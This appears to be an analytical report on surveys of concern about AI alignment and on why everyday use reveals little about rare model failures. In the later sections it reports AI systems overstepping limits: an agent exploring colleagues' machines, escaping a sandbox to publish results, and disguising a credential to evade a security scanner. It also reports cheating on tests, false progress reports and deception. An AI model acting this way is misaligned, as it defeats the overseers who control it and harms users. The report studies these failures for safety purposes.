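Karanam reports that about 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk, in both firms and universities. If working close to commercial products made researchers care less about these risks, the share should have been lower in firms.

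Researchers in firms were, however, more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This fits Field's finding that industry staff were the most inclined to think people overstate catastrophic risk. Researchers in firms also wrote about hype more often (7 per cent against 4 per cent). Nine per cent of them named jobs, compared with 7 per cent in universities, though a gap that small could be due to chance. Almost none of them mentioned the environment, compared with 2 per cent in universities.

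The similar figures for existential risk are evidence against a large effect of working in industry, but they can't rule out a small one. Only 23 per cent of respondents worked in industry or government. If they answered the open question as often as everyone else, they wrote about 850 answers, and 3 per cent of those is roughly 25 people. A real difference of a percentage point could easily go unnoticed in a group that size. The industry researchers in this sample had also all published research papers, so they may have little in common with an engineer who builds software on top of someone else's model.

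### What respondents had seen by July 2024

Tech Brew points out that the respondents answered before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. They also answered before the coding agents of 2025 and 2026. Most people's experience of AI in July 2024 was with chatbots that replied to one message at a time. A chatbot can confidently state a falsehood, and 4.0 per cent of respondents were most worried about such performance failures. But a chatbot usually has no tests to edit, so it has few chances to cheat in the way Zhong and colleagues later measured.

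Since then, many more researchers have given models access to their files and watched them work for hours. These researchers may now think about alignment more often, because its failures are easier to see, or less often, if the agents mostly did what people wanted. The answers from 2024 can't show how daily use of agents affects concern about alignment, so finding out would require asking the same question again.

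### Asking specialists to rate every risk

A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), took nearly the opposite approach. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times. After each round, the experts see the group's ratings and the anonymous reasons behind them, and can change their answers. This is meant to remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding while leaving real ones in place. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

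The experts considered 24 risks, each with a written definition. For every risk they knew about, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once on the assumption that they make practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks. Separately, every expert chose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. The highest-placed risks on each measure were:

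| Average severity if nothing changes (1 to 5) | Chosen among an expert's top three concerns |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities: 3.49 | Weapons and cyberattacks: 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics: 3.49 | Power centralisation: 23.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks: 3.49 | Disinformation and influence: 22.1% |
| Power centralisation: 3.47 | Loss of consensus reality: 21.6% |
| False information: 3.44 | Dangerous capabilities: 21.6% |

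The severity scores are so close that their order means little. Misalignment is in neither column, although nearly half of the panel, 125 people, listed it as an area of expertise. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines misalignment as AI acting against ethical standards or human goals, especially those of its designers or users.

Misalignment ranked higher on the chance of catastrophe than on average severity. Saeri and colleagues report that practical efforts would lower that chance by 8 percentage points to 9 per cent, so the experts must have put it at about 17 per cent if nothing changes. That is roughly the same as for competitive dynamics (16.6 per cent) and higher than for false information (12.8 per cent), both of which ranked above misalignment on average severity.

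Experts can give a risk a high chance of catastrophe but a lower average harm if they also think it quite likely to do little harm. Their comments suggest that this partly explains the results for misalignment. Some panellists thought the danger unlikely but potentially very sudden, while others found it implausible with current kinds of AI. One argued that any harm would come from human values imprinted on a model, not from goals of its own. The research team lists misalignment among the risks that experts disagreed about more, because there is no past record to base a probability on.

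The choice of categories affects these results much as it affected UCL's. The study's definition of dangerous capabilities includes deception and self-proliferation, and it lists misaligned systems as a possible cause of harm. An expert who feared that a deceptive system would copy itself out of its developer's control could have chosen "dangerous capabilities", "misalignment" or both. Finding out how many panellists were concerned about alignment would again require combining categories without counting anyone twice.

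Even when experts chose their top concerns from a list of 24 risks, they didn't always pick the ones the panel rated most severe. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may be part of the reason, since experts rated severity only for risks they knew about but chose their concerns from the whole list. A familiar problem may come to mind more readily than a remote one that specialists rate as worse.

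Nearly all the panel's members had at least two years' experience of working on AI risk, and some had nominated themselves, so the panel doesn't represent AI researchers in general. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, only nine worked for a leading AI company. Their answers are therefore very weak evidence of what people who build or use AI think. This group is probably at least as worried about AI as the average researcher, so it is notable that misalignment was not even among their five most common concerns. But the study covered only the next five years, and someone who expects AI systems to become capable of escaping human control in the 2030s could reasonably have named something else.

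### Other surveys with fixed choices

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe three other surveys of experts, none of which asks directly about alignment. One, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, received responses from 475 of its members. It made them choose between designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits and pursuing AGI directly, and 77 per cent prioritised the former. ESPAI's question on safety research didn't force such a trade-off, but an acceptable balance of risks and benefits covers much more than alignment. The AAAI survey also found that 76 per cent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This is compatible with the UCL respondents' belief that AGI is inevitable, because AGI could arrive much later or by other methods.

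In 2025 the Pew Research Center compared the American public with 1,013 people it called AI experts. The experts were more optimistic about AI, but like the public they wanted more regulation. Here, too, optimism about AI went together with support for addressing its risks.

For *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*, Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how much risk and benefit they saw. The largest group, 40.9 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6 per cent were simply positive, and 9.5 per cent were sceptical. Among the public, only 21.2 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits, and 4.4 per cent were positive. Scientists were much more convinced than the public that AI is beneficial, but most scientists who saw large benefits also saw large risks.

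## Do people who use AI every day worry less about it?

Americans who use AI heavily are much less likely than non-users to think it will harm the country overall. The gap is smaller for many specific harms, and in one survey it disappears for jobs and privacy. None of the surveys can show that using AI changed anyone's mind, and very few of their questions are about anything close to alignment.

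### What Claude's users worry about

The largest study of AI users' worries was run by Anthropic, which sells the chatbot Claude. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about what they wanted from AI and what they feared. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on the 80,508 people from 159 countries who took part.

Claude itself conducted the interviews. It put the same list of questions to everyone and chose follow-up questions to suit the answers. Anthropic then used Claude again as a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. The classifier gave each person one label for their main hope, but it could give them several for their worries. On average, people raised 2.3 worries, and about 11 per cent raised none. The three most common worries, and three others that bear on alignment, were:

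| Worry | What it covers | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | False answers, invented sources, time lost to checking | 26.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | Unemployment, inequality, stagnant wages | 22.3% |
| Autonomy and agency | AI deciding without oversight, people becoming passive | 21.9% |
| Overrestriction | Excessive safety measures, blocked legitimate requests | 11.7% |
| Sycophancy | AI agreeing too readily and encouraging delusions | 10.8% |
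| Existential risk | AI becoming uncontrollable or misaligned, extinction | 6.7% |

Existential risk was the least common of the 13 main worries among Claude's users, even though the category included both misalignment and loss of control. O'Donovan and colleagues counted those two separately when they asked AI researchers for their single greatest worry, and between 9 and 10 per cent of the researchers probably named something in the four related categories. A smaller share of Claude's users raised the subject, although they could name as many worries as they liked. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked different questions and sorted the answers differently, but it gives no sign that ordinary users think about alignment more than researchers do.

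Some users did describe milder forms of the problem under other headings. A chatbot that flatters people instead of correcting them isn't doing what most of them want, and "AI deciding without oversight" could refer to a misaligned system or to a careless employer. The complaint about excessive restrictions may come from people who think safety work has gone too far, but a model that refuses a reasonable request is also failing to do what its user intends.

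The study has serious limits as a measure of concern. Everyone in it had a Claude account, and Anthropic acknowledges that these were active users who had found enough value in AI to keep using it. They were interviewed by Anthropic's own product, which may have made some of them more polite. The order of the questions probably mattered too. Claude first asked what people hoped for, then whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Someone who has just said she hopes to get home in time to cook dinner is likely to think of things that would keep her at work, and may not think of human extinction.

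The study's main limitation is that it has no comparison group of non-users. The 6.7 per cent figure would be evidence that using AI lowers concern only if similar non-users had raised existential risk more often in the same interview.

### Hope and worry in the same person

The interviews are better evidence on whether people who benefit from AI stop noticing its harms. Anthropic matched five benefits with five related harms, for example pairing learning with the loss of independent thinking, and counted how often the same person raised both. People who valued AI for emotional support were about three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. In each of the other pairs, the benefit and harm occurred together at least 1.6 times as often as chance would predict. Lawyers were the most likely to report that AI had improved their decisions, and nearly half of them had also run into its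 unreliability themselves.

Anthropic considered whether the interview format had produced this pattern, but argued that the format should then have affected all five pairs about equally. People who confide in a chatbot at night have probably thought more about emotional reliance on AI than people who use it for spreadsheets, so they have more to say on both sides. This simpler explanation could apply to each pair to a different degree, so Anthropic's argument doesn't rule it out.

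Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that finding AI useful blinds people to its dangers, though it is compatible with a weaker version. Each of the five harms was closely connected to something people were already doing with AI, and loss of control was not among them. About 79 per cent of those who complained of unreliability had experienced it themselves, compared with 46 per cent of those who feared losing their ability to think and roughly a fifth of those who feared economic displacement. Daily use may keep people worried about problems they run into but do little to make them worry about loss of control, which no user has experienced.

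### Surveys that compare users with non-users

In November 2025 the research organisation NORC asked 1,090 American adults what AI would do to society over the next 20 years. Those who used AI more often were less likely to think it would make society worse. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 31 per cent of people who used AI daily in their personal lives thought so, compared with 47 per cent of weekly users, 63 per cent of occasional users and 65 per cent of people who never used it.

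A survey by the University of Pennsylvania gives a clearer idea of what lies behind this gap, because it also asked about particular areas of life. For Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 1,320 adults said in June and July 2026 whether AI's effect over the next ten years would be positive, negative or equally both. Heavy users were those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and light users had used it at most a few times. The shares who expected a negative effect were:

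| Area | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| The environment | 54% | 47% | 46% |
| Accuracy of news online | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were 25 percentage points less likely than non-users to expect a bad result for the country, but they were just as gloomy about jobs and privacy. These answers are consistent if heavy users expect the same harms but more benefits. For example, someone who expects AI to destroy jobs may answer "negative" when asked about the country as a whole, while someone who also expects it to cure diseases may answer "equal". Among heavy users, 37 per cent chose "equal", compared with 22 per cent of non-users. A few months earlier,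 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 72 per cent of heavy users expected AI to help medical research, compared with 31 per cent of non-users.

This matters for alignment because when someone rates AI's overall effect, we can't tell whether they have stopped worrying about a danger or have found more to like. The large gaps in both surveys come from questions about overall effect.

Surveys that ask about worry itself give mixed results. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 48 per cent of daily users said they were worried about AI in the summer of 2026, compared with half of all adults. Daily users made up 27 per cent of adults, so if exactly 50 per cent of all adults were worried, about 51 per cent of everyone else was. That 3-point gap is much smaller than NORC's 34-point gap, but the Rutgers team recruited its 5,154 respondents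 online without random sampling, so its figures may be less representative.

The best evidence that heavy users worry less about particular dangers comes from a survey of the general public that Anthropic commissioned. In late 2025 the polling company YouGov showed 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms and asked which worried them. Anthropic (2026) found that 54 per cent of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job losses, compared with 70 per cent of people who didn't use AI. It also found that the 6 per cent of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every harm on the list, including AI "going rogue".

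This is the closest any of these surveys comes to showing that heavy users worry less about misalignment. Anthropic thinks the difference probably reflects the outlook of people who adopt new technology early. Nearly two thirds of the heaviest users described themselves as early adopters, compared with 30 per cent of the public. If these people were relaxed about technology before they tried a chatbot, their lower level of worry may have nothing to do with AI's usefulness.

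The heaviest users worried less, but 74 per cent of them still wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71 per cent of the public. They were, however, less inclined to want AI development slowed or stopped. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 63 per cent of heavy users and 71 per cent of non-users said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, but in groups of that size an 8-point gap could easily be due to chance.

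Regulation covers much more than alignment, and there is no published comparison of users and non-users on the public poll question that is closer to alignment. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Support that broad must include many people who use AI, but respondents didn't have to give anything up to express it, as with the support for safety research in ESPAI.

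How heavy users behave is a separate question from how much they worry. In May 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 adults for the Washington AI Network, a forum on AI policy. The network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of those who used AI several times a day had acted on its advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere. Yet 34 per cent of daily users said they always check, more than twice the share among all adults. Someone who gets dozens of answers a week has many more chances both to check and not to. The forum released the poll to coincide with a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic and Microsoft, but the finding about unchecked advice does not flatter the industry's customers.

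### Why surveys about jobs disagree

The evidence seems most contradictory on jobs. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, surveyed more than 1,500 American workers. Its *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* reports that workers who didn't use AI were 31 points more likely than users to call it a threat to jobs in general, and 18 points more likely to call it a threat to their own careers. But George Ford of the Phoenix Center, another Washington research group, concluded that heavy users are the ones who see a threat to their own jobs.

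Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle*, used answers from 5,145 workers who had told the Pew Research Center whether AI would have a major impact on workers generally and on themselves. Let *s* be 1 for someone who expected a major impact on workers generally and 0 for anyone else, and let *h* be 1 for a heavy user and 0 for a lighter one. After Ford had adjusted for differences in age, income, industry and so on, the estimated probability *p* that a worker expected a major impact on herself was about

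*p* = 0.086 + 0.400*s* + 0.002*h* + 0.103*sh*.

Among workers who expected a major general impact, the probability was 0.49 for lighter users and 0.59 for heavy users, which is the 10-point difference that Ford emphasises. Among workers who didn't expect one, it was about 0.09 for both groups.

Pew asked about impact, which can be welcome, but Ford describes these answers as "concern". A programmer who thinks AI will transform her job and double her income would count as concerned. EIG's question separated good effects from bad ones, and 31 per cent of its respondents saw AI as an opportunity for their own careers. A heavy user could give the answer Ford calls "concern" in Pew's survey and the optimistic answer in EIG's.

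Pew's data are also old, from mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. More than a third of the workers reported using AI several times a day or almost constantly, which counted as heavy use. Most of them were probably thinking of tools such as voice assistants and recommendations on shopping sites. Their answers are weak evidence about people who now use a coding agent all day.

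Ford also writes that heavy use left general concern unchanged, but the published estimates don't establish this, because they cover only what workers expected for themselves. The coefficient of 0.002 means heavy use made almost no difference to personal expectations among people who foresaw no major general impact. Ford treats this as a check on the method, but it is a weak one, because people who think AI will hardly affect workers have little reason to expect a major effect on their own jobs, however often they use it.

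EIG's comparison has a different weakness. Workers who were dissatisfied with their careers, or who thought good jobs were hard to find, were much more likely to call AI a threat. Such beliefs together accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation that EIG's model could explain, and AI use for 37 or 38 per cent. EIG suggests that using AI may work like exposure therapy by making its limits more obvious. But pessimistic workers may also avoid AI because they already dislike where it is heading.

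Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used the interviews with Claude's users to estimate how much AI had sped up each person's work. People whom AI had slowed down, such as some artists and writers, were relatively likely to see a threat to their own jobs. Among everyone else, the perceived threat rose steadily with the speed-up. The users for whom AI was most useful were among the most worried about their jobs, which is the opposite of what the claim about usefulness predicts. Claude inferred both the speed-up and the fear from what people happened to mention, so the finding needs to be confirmed by a survey with direct questions about both.

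Comparing worries about work can also mislead, because many non-users don't have a job to lose. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's February and March survey, 31 per cent of heavy users and 26 per cent of non-users were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. But 43 per cent of the non-users weren't working, compared with 26 per cent of the heavy users. Leaving those people out reverses the order, with about 42 per cent of heavy users and 46 per cent of non-users worried. Both differences are too small to mean much.

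Fear of losing one's job is poor evidence of concern about alignment. An AI system that reliably does what an employer wants threatens an employee's job more than one that keeps cheating on its tests. A worker who becomes more anxious as AI tools improve may be thinking only about how well the tools work.

### Young people use AI more and worry more

In a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026, adults under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 or over to use chatbots (66 to 23 per cent) and to think AI would harm society (48 to 35 per cent). Some writers have argued from such age differences that heavy users are the most worried people, including Olson in *The people who use AI the most are also the most worried*, which reports the Pew figures accurately. But the young people who use chatbots may not be the ones who expect harm.

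An invented example shows how the inference can fail. Suppose a survey covers 100 younger and 100 older people:

| Group | Heavy users | Worried heavy users | Other people | Worried others | All worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 younger people | 60 | 24 | 40 | 26 | 50 |
| 100 older people | 20 | 3 | 80 | 32 | 35 |

The younger group uses AI more and worries more. Within each group, however, heavy users are less likely to be worried than everyone else, by 40 per cent to 65 among the young and 15 to 40 among the old. Overall, 34 per cent of heavy users are worried, compared with 48 per cent of everyone else. Concluding from the difference between the age groups that heavy users worry more would be an example of the ecological fallacy, which treats a relationship between groups as if it held between individuals.

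The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey found heavy AI users far less pessimistic about AI than non-users, but comparing age groups alone would give the opposite impression. Adults under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 or over to be heavy users (37 per cent compared with 21 per cent), and also more likely to expect AI to harm the country (47 per cent compared with 30 per cent).

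Even the age groups don't fully fit Olson's conclusion. Olson reports that 34 per cent of people aged 30 to 49 used a chatbot every day, compared with 31 per cent of people under 30. But in the full results, published for Pew in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), only 39 per cent of the 30-to-49 group expected AI to harm society. The pattern also depends on the question. Pew's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* reports that 55 per cent of adults under 30 and 59 per cent of those aged 65 or over felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, so on this measure the group that used chatbots least was the most concerned.

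National trends can mislead in the same way. According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share who felt more concerned than excited barely changed over the same period, from 51 to 52 per cent. This could mean that using a chatbot does nothing to reduce concern, or that new users became calmer while people who still avoided chatbots grew more alarmed.

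Pew's tables do break down expected harm by how much people had heard about AI, which is related to use but not the same. Gottfried and colleagues found that 39 per cent of people who had heard a lot expected AI to harm society, as did 41 per cent of those who had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot were more likely to expect a positive effect, by 20 per cent to 13. As with heavy users in the Annenberg survey, people more familiar with AI saw more benefits, but here the share expecting harm barely differed.

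### Software developers

Developers matter more to the claim than most daily users, because coding agents give them the best chance of seeing a model cheat. Most of the available evidence about them concerns jobs and trust. In the economic analysis of the Claude interviews, software engineers were more worried about losing their own jobs than elementary school teachers were. Across occupations, Anthropic found that when the share of tasks people already do with Claude was 10 percentage points higher, the share of workers who felt threatened was 1.3 percentage points higher.

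In an earlier test of the same interviewing method, Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 1,000 people from a range of occupations, about a sixth of whom worked in computing or mathematics. 86 per cent said AI saved them time and 65 per cent were satisfied with its role in their work, but 55 per cent were anxious about its effect on their future. In 79 per cent of interviews with a separate group of 125 scientists, trust and reliability were the main obstacle to using AI more. An information security researcher complained that having to check every detail of an agent's work defeated the purpose of using one.

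Neither study asked anyone about alignment directly. The planned topics for the professionals were their working habits, how much they trusted AI and what role they wanted it to have. A complaint that an agent needs constant checking could come from someone who has watched it delete inconvenient tests, or from someone tired of correcting its honest mistakes. They might both report low trust, so a developer's distrust of AI output isn't evidence that she gives alignment research a high priority. Complete trust wouldn't show that she gives it a low priority either, since she might trust today's models with her code and still want research on the systems of the 2030s.

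### What a sound test would need

A link between heavy use and optimism could arise in at least three ways. Using AI may reassure people, reassured people may use AI more, or something else, such as a well-paid office job, may encourage both. NORC found that 80 per cent of daily users trusted information from AI at least somewhat, compared with 20 per cent of people who never used it, and suggested that use and trust reinforce each other. That is plausible, but surveying each person only once can't show it.

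Following the same people over time would help show whether using AI more makes them worry less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has already interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. In the first survey, heavy users were 12 percentage points less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country, and in the second they were 25 points less likely. Over those months the share of Americans who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent. If some pessimistic users had given AI up, the gap would have widened without anyone changing their mind. Chance could also explain the wider gap. Researchers could check whether people who began to use AI more became less worried than people whose use stayed the same.

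Even that comparison could mislead, because a new job might change both a person's use of AI and their opinion of it. Randomising access would avoid this problem. For example, a large employer could give coding agents to a random half of its teams, and to the rest six months later. Researchers would survey everyone before the trial began and again just before the remaining teams got access. Since about half of American adults already use chatbots, a trial comparing agents with chatbots would be easier to run than one comparing AI with no AI.

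The questions would have to measure how readily people think of alignment and how they rank it against other issues, not only their opinions of AI in general. In a trial with developers, researchers could also record whether participants check an agent's changes to the tests before accepting them.

Such a trial would have to be large, because so few people bring up the subject unprompted. Suppose that 6.7 per cent of people would mention existential risk without access, as in the Claude interviews, and that access would lower this to 4.7 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance, the number of people needed in each group is about

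7.84 × (0.067 × 0.933 + 0.047 × 0.953) / 0.02² ≈ 2,100.

Giving access to whole teams would require even more participants, since colleagues influence one another's opinions. A trial with a few hundred participants could detect a large change in their general optimism but would probably miss this one.

Testing what participants know about AI would also be worthwhile. In the Rutgers survey, 82 per cent of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 per cent of all adults. But when Rutgers asked people to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, daily users got 49 per cent right, compared with 48 per cent for the whole sample. If concern fell in a trial while knowledge stayed the same, learning how the systems work would be unlikely to explain the change.

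## What can everyday use reveal about a model's alignment?

A year of daily use can teach someone a lot about a model's common, obvious failures but little about its rare or hidden ones, which include most of the failures that worry alignment researchers. Even someone who reasoned perfectly about that experience would learn less from it than they might expect.

### Failures that users see

Invented facts are the most familiar failure and part of the unreliability that Claude's users complained about most often. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for such failures in real ChatGPT conversations. Reasoning models searched for past conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judged whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published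 rules for its models' behavior.

One user felt a strong earthquake and asked ChatGPT where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on old sources, named a different earthquake and, when challenged, insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT kept promising work that it later admitted it couldn't do. A third asked for an Excel macro in ambiguous terms. The macro ChatGPT wrote deleted whole rows without making a backup, and the user lost all their data.

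Sheahan counts all three as misalignment because they break the Model Spec. Under Shah and colleagues' narrower definition, the earthquake answer and the macro look more like mistakes. The false progress reports come closer to misalignment, if the model had information showing that no work was going on. A user can therefore encounter much of what OpenAI calls misalignment without seeing anything that resembles the long-run worry.

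Flattery is harder to spot, because someone told that their business plan is brilliant may leave happy. OpenAI's method probably misses many of these cases because it starts from conversations that went badly, though it did find some faults that users apparently hadn't noticed.

People who use agents see them cheat on tests and sometimes do things that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives several examples from a model that the company built to work alone for long periods. In one, the model noticed that a resource it had been using was missing and began exploring the same employee's other machines. It also tried and failed to get into colleagues' machines. OpenAI judged the incident low-severity, but the model had no good reason to explore those machines.

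### Alignment work that passes for capability

Much of what people like about a chatbot comes from alignment work. After its first stage of training, a language model only predicts how a text continues. If someone types a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions like those on an exam paper. To turn it into an assistant, developers typically ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The language model already had most of the knowledge it needs, and this training gets it to use that knowledge for what the user wants. A user who gets a clear answer is likely to conclude that the model is clever, and has no particular reason to think about alignment.

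A newer example comes from OpenAI, which found that its long-running model got worse at remembering instructions as a job went on. Training it to remember them kept it aligned for longer, though to a user this would look like better memory.

Daily users may give alignment research too little credit because they see its successes as capability and notice alignment only when it fails. But their good opinion of the tools is also evidence that some alignment methods work. A model that does what millions of people ask has passed a real test, at least on requests where they can judge the result. Where they can't, training on their preferences rewards whatever sounds right to them. The same training plausibly encourages flattery, since people often prefer answers that agree with them.

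Some alignment work is invisible in everyday use because it keeps a model from being released. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond its instructions without checking back. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help.

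Customers might have liked GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent that acts without asking for instructions is convenient until it does something its user would have forbidden, and users don't notice a successful deception. But customers never got to use the model. They only experience models that companies choose to release, so their experience understates how often developers produce models with serious faults. The case is also evidence against the most pessimistic view of the problem, since OpenAI's tests caught the faults and the company acted on them.

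### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails in some particular way with probability *p* on each task. The chance that a user gets through *n* tasks without meeting the failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Someone who gives a model 50 tasks a day for 250 working days gives it 12,500 tasks in a year. If the failure happens once in 100,000 tasks, the chance of a year without one is 0.99999 to the power of 12,500, or about 0.88. So roughly 88 per cent of such users would never see it. But a million of them would give the model 12.5 billion tasks a year and meet the failure about 125,000 times. Other failure rates give very different results:

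| Failure rate per task | Users who see none in a year | Failures per year among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 4 in a million | 12.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29% | 1.25 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 88% | 125,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 12,500 |

Users will notice a failure that happens once in a thousand tasks, complain about it and perhaps switch to another product. If the failure happens once in 100,000 tasks, most of them can truthfully say they use the model all day and have never seen it.

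How much these failures matter depends on the harm they do. If each of the 125,000 failures cost someone ten minutes, a million people would lose about 21,000 hours a year in total, or just over a minute per person. If one failure in a thousand destroyed a company's records, 125 companies would lose their records every year. Most people's everyday experience would be almost the same in both cases.

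The calculation also works in reverse, to show which failure rates an uneventful record can rule out. Take the value of *p* at which a clean run of *n* tasks would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

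For the daily user, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/12,500, or about 1 in 4,200. Her year without a failure is good evidence against failures more common than that, but little evidence about rarer ones. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, she would need 300,000 tasks without a failure, which would take her 24 years.

One can also ask how far a clean year should change her mind. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that her model never fails in some serious way and that it does so once in 100,000 tasks. If it never fails, a clean year is certain, and if it fails at that rate, a clean year still has an 88 per cent chance. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it never fails rises from 50 per cent to

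1 / (1 + 0.88) ≈ 53 per cent.

If the alternative had been one failure in every thousand tasks, the same year of use would have settled the question. People often misjudge rare events, so many users may change their estimates by much more than three points. But the main difficulty is that one person's experience provides so little evidence about failures this rare.

### New models and new opportunities

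The rule of three applies only if future tasks are like past ones, the user would notice a failure, and the result of one task doesn't affect the next. These conditions roughly hold for a lawyer who summarises similar contracts with the same model and checks every summary, but much less so for people who keep moving to more capable models and giving them longer tasks.

Experience with one model doesn't necessarily apply to its successor. OpenAI gave its long-running model a public benchmark that involves training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only on Slack, an internal messaging service. The benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox, a sealed environment that was supposed to prevent this, delayed the model for about an hour before the model found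 a weakness and published the results. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. However many uneventful runs people had seen with those models, they could only have concluded that the sandbox was strong enough for them, not that it would contain a more capable one.

Companies also replace models quickly. In September 2026, as Gangwar notes, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then, within weeks, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Someone who switches to a new model every three months gives each one about 3,125 tasks, which is enough to rule out failure rates above roughly 1 in 1,000. Successive models from one company probably have a lot in common, so her experience with earlier models is some evidence about the new one. But nobody knows how much, and a change in training that makes a model more persistent may itself make the earlier record misleading.

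Conditions can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it has something to gain and is unlikely to be caught. Let *r* be the share of tasks that offer such an opportunity and *c* the chance that the model takes it. The failure rate per task is then

*p* = *r* × *c*,

and a clean record limits only the product. If one task in 100,000 offers an opportunity and the model takes every one, its failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so 88 per cent of daily users see nothing wrong in a year. Now suppose its developer puts the same model in charge of checking whether the next model is safe to release, as in the example at the start. Nearly every task might now offer an opportunity, and the model would fail nearly every time. An employee who had used it happily for a year to write emails would have had little warning.

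This model is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that released models behave this way. But using a model for emails and spreadsheets can't rule out such behavior, because those tasks rarely present the choice that would reveal it.

### Long jobs without supervision

When an agent works for hours, a single task stops being a sensible unit. Suppose that each step an agent takes has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going seriously wrong. For a job of ten steps, the risk is about 1 in 10,000. For a job of 10,000 steps it is

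1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent.

A user could have years of good experience with short requests and then see a failure in one of her first dozen long jobs, even if the model's reliability at each step stayed the same. The risk per step may also rise during a long job if the model loses track of its instructions in the way OpenAI observed.

Longer jobs also allow harm that no single step reveals. In another of OpenAI's examples, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. A security scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential and wrote that it was doing so to keep the scanner from recognising it. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards had to check the whole sequence of actions, because each one could seem acceptable by itself. A user who approves an agent's steps one at a time can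 miss harm for the same reason, and a user who looks only at the final result may see even less.

### Failures that nobody notices

If a user notices only one failure in ten, the upper bound on the total failure rate is ten times the bound on the rate of failures she would notice. After 12,500 tasks in which she noticed no failures, the bound on the total rate is about 1 in 420. If she would never notice a certain kind of failure, no amount of use can put a bound on how often it happens.

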